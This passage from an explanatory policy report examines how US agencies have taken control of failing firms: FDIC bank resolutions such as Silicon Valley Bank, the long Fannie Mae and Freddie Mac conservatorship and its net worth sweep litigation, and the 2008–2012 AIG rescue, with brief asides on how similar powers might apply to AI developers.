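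When the FDIC sells a failed bank's assets, it must try to get the highest return and the smallest loss, and to treat bidders fairly in a competitive process. These duties are almost entirely financial, which suits a bank whose creditors want their money back, but they would be much less suitable for a sale in which the buyer's identity mattered more than the price.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. It had also bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Sixth Report Pursuant to Section 202(e)* (2025) links sudden withdrawals at midsize banks to this combination of uninsured deposits and interest-rate exposure. California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023, and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

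Depositors had withdrawn money so quickly that the FDIC had no time for an ordinary auction, and it had no buyer that weekend. Under the least-cost test, uninsured depositors would probably have lost some of their money, and many start-ups might have been unable to pay their staff. On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would use the exception to protect every depositor. The FDIC opened Silicon Valley Bridge Bank the next day.

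The FDIC sold the bridge bank's business two weeks later to First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *First Citizens Assumes All Deposits and Loans of Silicon Valley Bridge Bank* (2023), the seventeen branches opened as First Citizens on March 27, and the depositors automatically became its customers.

Silicon Valley Bank had about $167 billion of assets when it failed. Fortune (2023) reported that First Citizens bought about $72 billion of them, essentially the loans, at a discount of $16.5 billion (roughly 23 percent), and that the FDIC kept about $90 billion to sell later. The FDIC also agreed to share losses or gains on some of the loans.

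The FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion, about 12 percent of the bank's assets. This was the highest estimate for any government-assisted bank sale, according to S&P Global's *Deal for failed Silicon Valley carries record estimated cost to FDIC* (2023). Banks finance the fund, so taxpayers did not pay the cost directly. Fortune pointed out that banks can pass some of it on to customers through higher fees or lower interest.

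The bank's customers could use their money on Monday morning, which was the main purpose of the rescue. But deposits fell from about $119 billion at closure to the $56.5 billion that First Citizens took on, according to S&P Global. Although the government's guarantee of all deposits kept the bank running long enough to sell, more than half the money had apparently left in about two weeks. Because the rescue depended on a decision by the Treasury secretary, it is a weaker precedent for routine use than an ordinary FDIC sale.

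### Why the FDIC seldom acts as a conservator

The FDIC can also act as a conservator, but according to its handbook it has done so only twice. Both times, it was appointed by the Office of Thrift Supervision, a savings bank regulator that closed in 2011 under a law Congress passed in 2010.

One of the two banks was IndyMac, a California mortgage lender that its regulator closed on July 11, 2008, after a run. The FDIC became receiver of the old bank and moved most of the business into a new one, IndyMac Federal Bank, which it ran as conservator. In March 2009 the FDIC sold the new bank to a group of private investors, who renamed it OneWest. The conservatorship worked much like a bridge bank, keeping the business open for eight months until there was a buyer. The original bank never went back to its owners.

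Conservatorship seems to give the FDIC few advantages over receivership. The legal powers are similar, but a conservator has half as long to hold off contract terminations and lawsuits. More importantly, a conservator takes on the whole bank, including its bad debts and pending lawsuits, while a receiver can move the healthy parts to a buyer or a bridge bank and leave the rest behind. Keeping a weak bank open can also increase its losses while customers leave, and the least-cost test gives the FDIC a strong reason to sell quickly.

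The government used conservatorship more widely during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. The Resolution Trust Corporation, a temporary agency Congress created to deal with failed savings institutions, received them already in conservatorship. This gave it time and control over their computer systems, so it could sell branches separately to smaller buyers. According to the FDIC's handbook, such a breakup is harder when a failing bank is still open under its old managers. So a conservatorship can help prepare a company for sale, especially one whose parts are difficult to separate.

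The FDIC once could also keep a failing bank open by lending to it, if the bank got new managers and private investors took most of the ownership. The FDIC used this option only twice after 1992, and Congress ended it with the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010.

### Title II and resolution plans

Ordinary FDIC receivership covers insured banks but not other financial companies whose failure can endanger the economy. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went into bankruptcy in September 2008, exemptions in bankruptcy law let its trading partners immediately end their contracts and sell the collateral they held. This spread the losses, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Congress responded with Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets the FDIC act as receiver of a financial company whose bankruptcy would threaten financial stability.

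The approvals are much like those for the least-cost exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors and two-thirds of the FDIC's directors must recommend a receivership. For a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes instead of the FDIC, and for an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve. The recommendation must assess whether a private rescue is likely and why bankruptcy would not work. The Treasury secretary then decides in consultation with the president.

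If the company's board agrees, the secretary appoints the FDIC without going to court. Otherwise the secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington. The company can oppose it at a confidential hearing, and the judge has 24 hours to rule. According to the U.S. Code, the judge considers only whether the secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is a financial company in default or in danger of default. If the judge does not rule in time, the petition succeeds automatically. The company can appeal within 30 days, but the receivership goes ahead in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly discloses the petition risks a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.

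Court review is extremely limited, and secrecy keeps shareholders and creditors from knowing that there is anything to contest. Such limited review is easier to justify when the question is whether a company can pay its debts, since a judge can check the accounts in a day, than when the trigger is more a matter of opinion. A company also qualifies only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities, which seems to exclude an AI developer.

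Title II receivership ends after three years. The FDIC can extend it by a year if its chairperson certifies to Congress that more time is necessary, and by another year if the Treasury secretary also agrees and the FDIC reports how it will finish. Only unfinished lawsuits can justify any further extension. These limits are much firmer than those on the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and a law on temporary control of other companies could copy them.

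Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act also requires the largest financial companies to submit resolution plans, or living wills, showing how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly without seriously harming the financial system. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve review the plans, which also require companies to simplify their corporate structures. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, so the requirement did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank.

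A separate rule required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to file plans that would help the FDIC act as their receiver, as the FDIC (2024) explained when revising the rule. A plan evidently does not guarantee a quick sale, because a bank can fail in a way its plan did not cover.

As far as is publicly known, the government has never used Title II. In April 2024 the FDIC published a report on how it would apply the law to one of the largest banks. It would take over only the parent company, whose shareholders and creditors would absorb the losses, while the subsidiaries kept operating. The same day, the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, acknowledged that until the agency had done this successfully, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

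### What the speed depends on

Most depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, because no one has lost insured money in a bank failure since deposit insurance began in 1934. The FDIC can also draw immediately on a fund that banks have already paid into, so it does not have to ask Congress for money. A failing bank usually has many possible buyers, because other banks run the same kind of business under the same supervisors and want its customers.

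A bank's assets are also easier to value than those of most companies. Loans have payment schedules and often collateral, so valuers can learn a lot from a sample in a few days. Finally, the FDIC has had a lot of practice. More than 500 banks failed during and after the 2008 crisis, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and the agency revises its methods after each wave of failures.

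The procedure becomes slower or less certain when one of these conditions is missing. Silicon Valley Bank had mostly uninsured depositors and no buyer ready, so it needed a government guarantee and two weeks in a bridge bank. The biggest banks have very few possible buyers, which is one reason the FDIC's Title II plan relies on keeping the subsidiaries operating instead of selling the whole company over a weekend.

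The speed also depends on the FDIC ignoring the old owners' wishes. FDIC control usually ends with a sale to another bank, and the shareholders, who are paid last, rarely receive anything. At Silicon Valley Bank, the shareholders owned a parent company that filed for bankruptcy a week after the closure. By law, if the FDIC sets up a temporary bank to hold insured deposits and later sells stock in it, the old bank's shareholders get the first chance to buy, but they must pay with new money.

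## Why has the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lasted so long?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks and other lenders, who can use the cash to make new loans. The two companies bundle the loans into securities, sell the securities to investors, and promise to keep paying those investors if homeowners default. They charge a guarantee fee for this promise, and lenders pass most of it on to borrowers (Yin 2025, *Privatizing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the wrong way*). Both companies have federal charters but private shareholders, and their shares have traded publicly since 1968 (Fannie Mae) and 1989 (Freddie Mac).

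The FDIC usually hands a failed bank to a buyer within days or months. FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 with powers that Congress had modeled on the FDIC's, and it was still running them in December 2026, although both had been profitable again since 2012. The law allowed the conservatorship to last this long, but the main obstacles to ending it are the terms of the Treasury's rescue and the lack of agreement about what should come next.

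### The takeover

Before 2008, investors assumed that the government would rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although no law promised it. Yin, an economist who served in the Biden administration, says this assumption let the companies borrow cheaply, hold large amounts of mortgage securities for profit, and keep small reserves. When the housing market collapsed, they quickly ran out of money.

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which Congress passed in July 2008, created FHFA and let its director appoint the agency as conservator or receiver of either company. As conservator, FHFA may take any authorized action it determines to be in the best interests of the company or of the agency itself, and the Supreme Court has read the agency's interests to include those of the public. The Act also bars courts, with a few exceptions, from doing anything to "restrain or affect" FHFA's work as conservator.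 It let the Treasury buy the companies' shares only until the end of 2009, but it set no time limit on the conservatorship.

FHFA took control on September 6, 2008, with the consent of both boards. Its director, James Lockhart, said FHFA would operate the companies until they were stable, with the aim of returning them to normal business. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, called the conservatorship a "time out" during which policymakers should decide what the companies ought to become. Both men described a temporary conservatorship, but Lockhart's would end when the companies recovered and Paulson's when politicians agreed on a new design.

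### What the Treasury got for its money

FHFA controlled the companies but had no money to put into them. The Treasury provided the money under agreements the two agencies signed as the conservatorship began. It promised each company up to $100 billion (U.S. Supreme Court, 2021), and the agencies later raised the limit twice.

In return, each company gave the Treasury a million shares of senior preferred stock and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of its common stock for almost nothing. The Treasury was in effect the companies' lender, and they needed its consent to pay dividends to other shareholders or to leave conservatorship for anything other than receivership.

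The senior preferred stock carries a liquidation preference, the amount the Treasury must receive before any other shareholder gets anything if the company is wound up. Every dollar that a company drew from the Treasury added a dollar to this preference. The company also owed a yearly dividend of 10 percent of the preference, due quarterly. It could add the dividend to the preference instead of paying cash, but at a rate of 12 percent, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2026).

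Fannie Mae eventually drew $116.1 billion from the Treasury and Freddie Mac drew $71.3 billion, according to FHFA figures that Krimminger and Calabria cite. Together with a small initial amount, these draws gave the Treasury a liquidation preference of about $189 billion, on which the companies owed about $19 billion a year in dividends.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac often earned less than the dividend they owed the Treasury, so they had to draw money from the Treasury to pay it. If they earned $10 billion in a year when the dividend was $19 billion, they would draw the missing $9 billion, which would raise the Treasury's liquidation preference to $198 billion and the next year's dividend to $19.8 billion. Each such draw also left less of the Treasury's promised money to cover real losses.

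### The net worth sweep

On August 17, 2012, FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10 percent dividend with what became known as the net worth sweep. At the end of each quarter, the companies now had to pay the Treasury any net worth above a small reserve, which was to shrink to zero by 2018.

The table compares the two rules for both companies together, ignoring the reserve. The first two rows use invented figures, and the last uses the D.C. Circuit's figures for 2013.

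| Profit in the year | Paid under the 10% dividend | Effect on the companies | Paid under the sweep | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $19 billion | Draw $9 billion more from the Treasury | $10 billion | Keep nothing, draw nothing |
| $30 billion | $19 billion | Keep $11 billion | $30 billion | Keep nothing, draw nothing |
| About $130 billion (2013) | $19 billion | Keep about $111 billion | $130 billion | Keep nothing, draw nothing |

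In a weak year the sweep helped the companies because it spared them a further draw. In any year when they earned more than $19 billion, it took everything they would otherwise have kept. Both companies recorded very large one-time tax gains in 2013, so the second row is a better guide to ordinary years. Under the old terms, though, those gains would have given the companies a large cushion against losses, and the Treasury received them instead.

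A company needs capital to leave conservatorship in sound condition, and it can get it by keeping its profits or selling new shares. The sweep took the profits. It also made a share sale hopeless, because nobody would pay much for shares in a company that had agreed to give all its profits to someone else. The companies could therefore have stayed profitable indefinitely without getting closer to an exit.

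Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's payments to the Treasury did not reduce what they owed. By the end of September 2014 they had paid $218.7 billion, about $31 billion more than they had drawn, but the Treasury's liquidation preference was as large as before. By the end of 2022, according to the D.C. Circuit, they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have paid under the original 10 percent dividend.

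Under the 2008 terms, the dividends that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid on the Treasury's $187 billion did not reduce the principal, just as a homeowner who pays only interest still owes the full loan. Krimminger and Calabria's claim that the companies had long since repaid the Treasury would be true if the money had been an interest-free loan. The better objection to the profit sweep is that it put no limit on the dividends, so the companies could never use a good year to pay down the principal.

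### Profits the companies keep but do not own

The Treasury and FHFA have since loosened the sweep. In December 2017 they let each company keep a reserve of $3 billion, and in September 2019 they raised this to $25 billion for Fannie Mae and $20 billion for Freddie Mac. In January 2021 they let both companies keep their earnings until they met their capital requirements.

The companies no longer pay the Treasury a cash dividend, but the Treasury's liquidation preference rises by a dollar for each dollar they add to their net worth. If their net worth is $100 billion and the preference is $300 billion, keeping $25 billion in earnings raises their net worth to $125 billion and the preference to $325 billion. Their net worth is still $200 billion less than the preference.

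The change makes the companies safer, because they have $25 billion more to absorb losses before they need the Treasury's money. It doesn't help the other shareholders, because the Treasury is paid before them and its claim grows as fast as the companies do. An investor could therefore say that the companies were no closer to returning to their owners, even though a regulator could reasonably say that they were recovering.

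Michael Burry, an investor who has owned shares in both companies, put the Treasury's liquidation preference at about $388 billion in October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Michael Burry shifts Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac bets*. He estimated that existing common shareholders would lose at least 90 percent of their ownership if the Treasury exchanged the preference for common stock. He had a financial interest in this prediction, because he had just sold his common shares and bought junior preferred shares, which he expected to do better in such an exchange. But the size of the preference makes his estimate plausible.

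### Did FHFA break the law?

Krimminger and Calabria argue that the sweep of profits to the Treasury kept Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from becoming "sound and solvent," the condition a conservator must restore. In their reading, this means at a minimum that a company has the capital its regulators require. The sweep prevented the two companies from building capital, and in January 2015 FHFA director Melvin Watt told Congress that this was still the policy.

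They also argue that the government may recover only what it put into a rescue. They say the FDIC and the other agencies that dealt with failed banks never considered imposing harsher terms after a rescue had begun, or using the rescue to strip out the remaining value. They add that Treasury officials wrote in internal documents that they would not let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recover or return any value to shareholders and others with a stake.

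Their broader concern is that if the government can change the terms of a rescue in its own favor, investors, lenders and suppliers won't know in advance how a failing company will treat them, and will charge more to deal with any company that might end up under government control. Investors in AI developers could reach the same conclusion if Congress created a conservatorship for those companies.

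The legal part of the argument has weak points. Under the Act, FHFA "may" take the action necessary to make a company sound and solvent, and the D.C. Circuit has treated such wording as permission rather than a duty. Krimminger and Calabria also rely on the FDIC's record of rehabilitating banks, but neither of the FDIC's two conservatorships returned a bank to its owners, and its loans to open banks often came at a heavy cost to shareholders. They also accuse FHFA of ignoring a requirement to maintain the companies as "private shareholder-owned" firms, but that requirement comes from a list of factors that the Treasury had to consider when it bought the stock.

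The government replied that the sweep ended the circular borrowing. The Supreme Court largely accepted this in *Collins v. Yellen*, a case that shareholders had brought to undo the sweep. The sweep removed the risk that dividends would use up the Treasury's commitment, so all of the remaining money was available to support the companies in bad quarters. The Court held that FHFA could therefore have reasonably concluded that the sweep served members of the public who depend on a stable mortgage market. Because FHFA had acted within its powers, the Act barred the courts from interfering. The justices decided the case on June 23, 2021, by seven votes to two, according to SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Yellen*.

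The Court found the sweep lawful because FHFA could reasonably have believed that it helped the public, even if another option would have been better for the companies. FHFA and the Treasury could have ended the circular borrowing by letting the companies pay less in weak years and keep the surplus in good ones. The circular borrowing therefore explains why the dividend needed to fall in bad years, but not why the Treasury took all the profits.

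Nielson (2021) quotes a remark from the oral argument that giving the companies' net worth to the Treasury was "nationalizing the company". The private shareholders legally kept their shares, but they had already lost their votes, and after 2012 they lost the profits too. They had little left beyond the hope that a later government would change the terms.

The Court also held that the 2008 Act violated the separation of powers by letting the president remove FHFA's director only for cause. From then on, the president could remove the director, who runs the conservatorship, at will. This part of the decision has probably affected the conservatorship more than the first. Paul Weiss's memo *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional* concluded that the ruling made it unlikely that courts would ever unwind the sweep.

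Other shareholders argued that the sweep took private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported that an appeals court rejected this argument in 2025, following the court's own decision in a similar case three years earlier. The court reasoned that Congress had given FHFA the power to put the public's interests ahead of the shareholders', so the shareholders had no property right that the sweep could take.

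The one shareholder claim that succeeded relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. Under this rule of state contract law, someone with discretion under a contract must not use it arbitrarily or unreasonably to deprive the other side of what both reasonably expected. The shareholders argued that they had a contract with the companies, which FHFA now ran, and that they could not have expected FHFA to eliminate any possibility of a dividend.

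The first jury failed to agree in 2022. The second found for the shareholders in 2023, after hearing that the sweep was unprecedented. It also heard that two weeks before announcing the sweep, the Treasury and FHFA had received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits were higher than the 10 percent dividend. The agencies had responded by pushing harder for the change. This counts against the official explanation, though one good quarter did not prove that the companies could keep paying the old dividend.

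The jury awarded $612.4 million, based on the $1.6 billion the companies' shares lost on the day of the announcement, and interest brought the judgment to $812 million. FHFA appealed, arguing that *Collins* had settled the matter. On July 24, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the judgment. It reasoned that *Collins* concerned FHFA's authority under the Act, whereas the jury had decided what the shareholders could reasonably expect. The Act forbids courts to restrain the conservator, so they cannot order FHFA to stop the sweep, but an award of damages lets the sweep continue.

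For the same reason, the court refused to award a group of shareholders about $48 billion, roughly what investors had originally paid for their shares. Paying it would have meant cancelling their shares and reorganizing the companies' finances. In October 2026 the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*, so FHFA could appeal only to the Supreme Court.

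The judgment equals about half of one percent of the extra $151.2 billion that the Treasury received, so it does little to deter a repeat. It may even leave future shareholders with less protection. The court pointed out that if FHFA sold new shares and then imposed another sweep, the buyers could not call it unprecedented. Anyone who buys shares in Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac while the government still controls them has to allow for that risk.

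### Why nobody has ended it

The 2008 Act sets no deadline for ending a conservatorship, and the courts will not impose one. The Act does require FHFA to end a conservatorship and place the company in receivership if the company's debts exceed its assets for about two months. The Treasury's money was meant to prevent that.

The missing deadline explains why no official ever had to end the conservatorship, but not why so few wanted to. A deadline might have worked badly here, because if it had passed without an agreement, the law would have pushed two companies that support most of the US mortgage market toward liquidation.

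The Treasury's financial interest is a better explanation for the early years. Krimminger and Calabria wrote that the government was using the companies as "cash cows", and the timing of the sweep and the size of the payments support their claim. In 2013 alone, the federal budget gained more than $100 billion from the sweep, which needed no vote in Congress. But the Treasury gave up these payments between 2019 and 2021, and the conservatorship continued. The Treasury could also have raised a lot of money by exercising its warrants and selling the shares, so a government interested only in revenue might have ended the conservatorship sooner.

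Officials also worry about mortgage rates. Investors accept a low return on the companies' securities because they expect the government to back them. Without that backing, the companies would have to charge higher guarantee fees. Yin cites an estimate by Daniel Hornung and Ben Sampson, at Stanford, that typical borrowers could pay up to $2,000 more a year. He adds that, without the backing, investors would stop buying the securities in a crisis, when the housing market most needed their money.

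This is a strong reason to keep the government's guarantee, but not necessarily the conservatorship, since the Treasury could leave its commitment in place after the companies were released. Yin responds that private owners with a government guarantee would again have reason to take large risks at the public's expense, as they did before 2008, unless strict rules on capital, investments and executive pay prevented it. FHFA would still regulate the companies after a release, and it already has many of the powers needed to write such rules. But Yin doubts that rules written in good times would last, and the companies' history gives his view some support.

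Only Congress can give the companies a permanent and explicit guarantee or rewrite their charters, and it has never agreed on how. In 2013 a House committee approved a bill to wind down both companies and leave most of the mortgage market without a federal guarantee. In 2014 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill to replace them with a new federal insurer, which would cover losses beyond those absorbed by private investors. Neither bill reached a vote in its full chamber. In December 2015 Congress prohibited the Treasury from selling or giving up its senior preferred stock in the companies before 2018 without new legislation. This made it harder to end the conservatorships, but Congress did not specify what should replace them.

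The deadlock comes from disagreement over what the companies should become after the conservatorship and who should own them. Some conservatives want private companies with no government backing. Yin wants a guarantee with strict rules. Large shareholders want the Treasury to write down its claim, which would make their shares far more valuable. If the Treasury instead converted its claim into common stock, it would own nearly all of both companies, and the existing common shareholders would bear the loss. Every option gives someone a reason to oppose it, and releasing the companies would force the government to choose.

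Much of what is needed to end the conservatorships lies beyond the conservator's control, as Mark Calabria's career shows. Four years after he and Krimminger published their criticism, he became FHFA's director and declared that he aimed to end the conservatorships. He and the Treasury agreed on the changes of 2019 and 2021 that let the companies keep their earnings. In January 2021 they also set conditions under which FHFA could release the companies without further consent from the Treasury. But the Treasury kept its claim, and the companies had far less capital than they needed. President Biden removed Calabria on the day the Supreme Court decided *Collins*. In January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, FHFA and the Treasury restored the Treasury's right to consent.

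A determined critic ran FHFA for more than two years without getting the companies out of conservatorship. He might have succeeded with another term, but an exit that depends on several administrations in a row keeping the same policy can easily fail.

The most important reason seems to be the lack of an agreed end state. The Treasury's claim seems nearly as important, because any exit has to settle it and its size raises the stakes. Officials are also reluctant to risk any solution because they fear it would raise mortgage rates. Meanwhile, the conservatorship works tolerably well, and by ending the emergency it removed most of the pressure for an exit. Lenders can sell their loans, investors trust the securities, and Yin writes that there is "no urgency" to change anything.

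### The attempt of 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second administration seemed well placed to end the conservatorship. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and the president could dismiss FHFA's director at will. He also controlled the Treasury, whose consent the companies needed. In May 2025 Trump said that he was working on taking the companies public and that the government would keep its implicit guarantees. In August, press reports described a sale of 5 to 15 percent of the companies' stock, which might raise about $30 billion.

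The government could sell a minority of the companies' shares to private investors while FHFA remained conservator. Yin criticized a proposal by the largest common shareholder for a stock sale before the conservatorship was settled, because it could limit policymakers' later choices. The new investors would have had a reason to oppose any later rule that lowered their profits.

At the end of 2025 the administration indicated that a sale could take place by the second quarter of 2026, but none did. By late October 2026, Asianet Newsable reported, Fannie Mae's shares had fallen 65 percent since the start of the year and Freddie Mac's 67 percent. The declines suggest that investors had stopped expecting a quick and generous exit from conservatorship.

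Michael Burry said that higher interest rates, a weak housing market, the war with Iran and the Treasury's strained finances had made release from conservatorship a lower priority, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Michael Burry Is Swapping Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Common Stock*. *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) links the failure to Trump and to Bill Pulte, FHFA's director. These accounts are compatible, because a president who worries about the cost of buying a house has little reason to risk higher mortgage rates for a share sale.

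Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on October 20, 2026, that he imagined the administration would be "tackling the ownership structure" in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). His stated priority was to keep mortgage rates from rising relative to the rates on government debt. That condition is sensible, but it could justify almost any delay, because any change to the companies' ownership carries some risk of violating it.

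Two days later Trump signed an executive order on housing costs. One provision authorized FHFA's director to have the two companies test a program that identifies borrowers who no longer need mortgage insurance and prompts the cancellation of their policies, according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Targets Mortgage Insurance, Manufactured Housing, and Title Insurance*. The program may well save homeowners money, but it also shows why a president might prefer to keep the conservatorship, since an administration that controls the companies can use them for housing policy without asking shareholders or Congress. Krimminger and Calabria complained about this under a Democratic administration in 2015.

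The time left in Trump's term is short for an operation of this size. *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that Bose George, an analyst at the investment bank KBW, thought in September that the opportunity in 2027 was already narrowing as attention moved to the 2028 election. The Treasury's warrants under the 2008 agreements expire in September 2028, which might still force a decision. But FHFA, acting for the companies, could agree with the Treasury to extend them, and the two agencies have rewritten the agreements many times.

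## Why did government control of AIG end after four years?

Ten days after FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the US government took control of American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurance company. The government committed $182 billion to AIG, about as much as the two mortgage companies drew from the Treasury, and at one point owned 92 percent of its stock. It had sold all its shares by the end of 2012.

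The government controlled AIG without ever placing it in conservatorship or receivership, first as a lender that held most of the votes through a trust and later as an ordinary majority shareholder.

### A loan instead of a takeover law

Most of AIG's insurance businesses were sound in 2008. The trouble came mainly from a division that sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on debts. Many of the debts depended on risky home loans, and when those debts lost value, the swaps' buyers could demand cash from AIG as security.

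On Friday, September 12, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, that it urgently needed $13 to 18 billion. By the end of the weekend the figure was over $75 billion, according to Chief Judge Prost's 2017 ruling in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*. On Monday, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and credit rating agencies downgraded AIG. The downgrades set off demands for cash that AIG could not meet.

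The New York Fed first asked a group of private banks to lend to AIG, but they could not agree on terms. No agency had the power to take over the company as the FDIC takes over a bank. Hundreds of US and foreign regulators oversaw AIG's subsidiaries and had no practical way to act together. The New York Fed's *Actions Related to AIG* argues that if AIG had gone bankrupt, regulators would have seized those subsidiaries and customers would have cashed in their policies. The New York Fed was defending its own decision, but Judge Wheeler (2015), who ruled against the government in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. USA*, also thought that a collapse would probably have spread around the world.

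On September 16 the Federal Reserve's board used section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances" to borrowers that could not get credit elsewhere. According to Federal Reserve Board (2008), AIG could borrow up to $85 billion for 24 months, at 8.5 percentage points above the rate banks charged each other. It had to pledge all its assets and was expected to repay the loan by selling businesses. The government would receive 79.9 percent of the company and could veto dividends.

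AIG's directors met that day to consider the offer. The Treasury secretary had already told the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, that he would have to leave. All but one of the directors thought the loan was better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted. Edward Liddy, whom the government had chosen, took over on September 18. Shareholders had no vote. In two days the government had changed the management and gained effective control of the company, much as a conservator would, but it needed the board's consent.

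### The trust

The government's own lawyers doubted that it could legally hold the AIG shares it now had a right to. The Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend but did not mention owning companies, and Congress had not given the Treasury money to buy AIG's stock. Being both lender and owner also gave the government a conflict of interest, because a lender wants its money back soon, while an owner may prefer to wait for a higher share price.

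The New York Fed's solution was a trust that held the stake for the Treasury's benefit. According to the New Bagehot Project's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, a Yale case study, the trust paid $500,000 for preferred stock that carried votes and could later become common stock. The stake stayed just below 80 percent because at that level the government would have had to include AIG in its own accounts.

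The New York Fed appointed three trustees in January 2009 after consulting the Treasury. They had full discretion over how to vote the stock, but could not nominate anyone to AIG's board who had been a senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury in the previous year. By 2010 they had nominated 11 of the 13 directors. The agreement also required them to write a plan for disposing of the stock, though they needed the New York Fed's approval to sell. They apparently never completed the plan, because the Treasury took over the sale.

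The trustees' independence is disputed. One had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years, and another was chairing the board of the Dallas Fed. The trustees did not attend AIG's board meetings, but New York Fed observers did. The New York Fed also had staff at the company and a contractual right to approve decisions that might affect repayment.

Wheeler concluded that the trust was not truly independent. In a related case, another federal judge relied on the wording of the trust agreement to find that the New York Fed did not control AIG. The trust seems to have settled who could legally own the shares. It is less clear that it kept officials from influencing the company, since the New York Fed could also do so as AIG's lender.

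### More money, then repayment

The first loan kept AIG from failing but did not stabilize it. In October 2008 the New York Fed agreed to provide up to $37.8 billion more in exchange for securities. In November the government cut the interest rate on the original loan to 3 percentage points above the benchmark and extended the loan to five years. The Treasury bought $40 billion of AIG preferred stock through the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress had created in October. The New York Fed also lent to two new companies that bought mortgage securities from AIG and its trading partners. In March 2009 the Treasury offered almost $30 billion more.

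Wheeler thought the original terms were punitive. He put the interest at 12 percent, while Citibank and Morgan Stanley could borrow at about 3.5 percent. The New York Fed says the rate was comparable to what the private banks had considered charging. The government eased the terms within two months because AIG needed more time to sell assets. By contrast, when dividends became too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government took all their profits instead.

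AIG raised most of the money to repay the New York Fed from its two largest foreign life insurers, AIA and ALICO. It moved them into separate companies, and the New York Fed canceled $25 billion of AIG's debt in exchange for preferred stakes of the same value in those companies. Money from any sale had to be used first to buy back these stakes.

The British insurer Prudential agreed in March 2010 to buy AIA for $35.5 billion, but the deal collapsed in June. AIG then sold shares in AIA on the Hong Kong stock exchange for about $20.5 billion, and the American insurer MetLife bought ALICO for $16.2 billion in cash and securities.

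Few people could have known by then that the rescue would pay off. In November 2009, Jeb Hensarling, a member of Congress's TARP oversight panel, complained that the panel had yet to report on the Treasury's exit strategy, according to ThinkAdvisor's *TARP Watchdog Show Us the AIG Exit* (2009). In June 2010 the panel called the final cost or profit "unknowable" and warned of severe losses, according to City A.M.'s *US watchdog panel slams AIG bailout*.

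### Turning the stake into ordinary shares

On January 14, 2011, AIG finished repaying the New York Fed's loan. The trust exchanged its preferred stock for 563 million common shares, gave them to the Treasury and dissolved. The Treasury converted its own preferred stock as well, bringing its total to 1.655 billion common shares, or 92 percent of the company. The other shareholders, who had expected to keep about 20 percent, now had about 8 percent.

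This conversion probably did more than any other step to make the exit possible. Until then the government had mostly held claims that ranked ahead of the common stock, and few investors want shares that rank below such large claims. Afterwards the government held common stock like other shareholders and could sell it in portions on the stock market.

The government also gave up its protection against a fall in AIG's share price. Insurance Journal's *Timeline of U.S. Government's Rescue, Sale of AIG* (2012) records that by August 2011 the shares had lost half their value since the start of the year.

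The Treasury sold its shares in six public offerings between May 2011 and December 2012, at an average price of $31.18. The September 2012 offering raised $20.7 billion, the largest sale of common stock in the US up to that time, according to *AIG repays U.S. government assistance "with a significant profit for taxpayers"* by Goldman Sachs, which led the offering. The last 234 million shares sold for $32.50 each.

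The government reported a total gain of $22.7 billion on the rescue (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock*), of which the Federal Reserve earned $17.7 billion and the Treasury earned $5.0 billion. But the Treasury's figure includes about $17.6 billion from the trust's shares, which had cost the government almost nothing. Without those shares, the Treasury would have lost more than $12 billion on its investment in AIG. The gain is also weak evidence about whether the rescue was a sensible bet in 2008, since the government took a large risk and happened to make a profit.

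### Starr v. United States

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011 on behalf of itself and other shareholders, and sought more than $20 billion at trial. Starr's chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had been AIG's chief executive until 2005.

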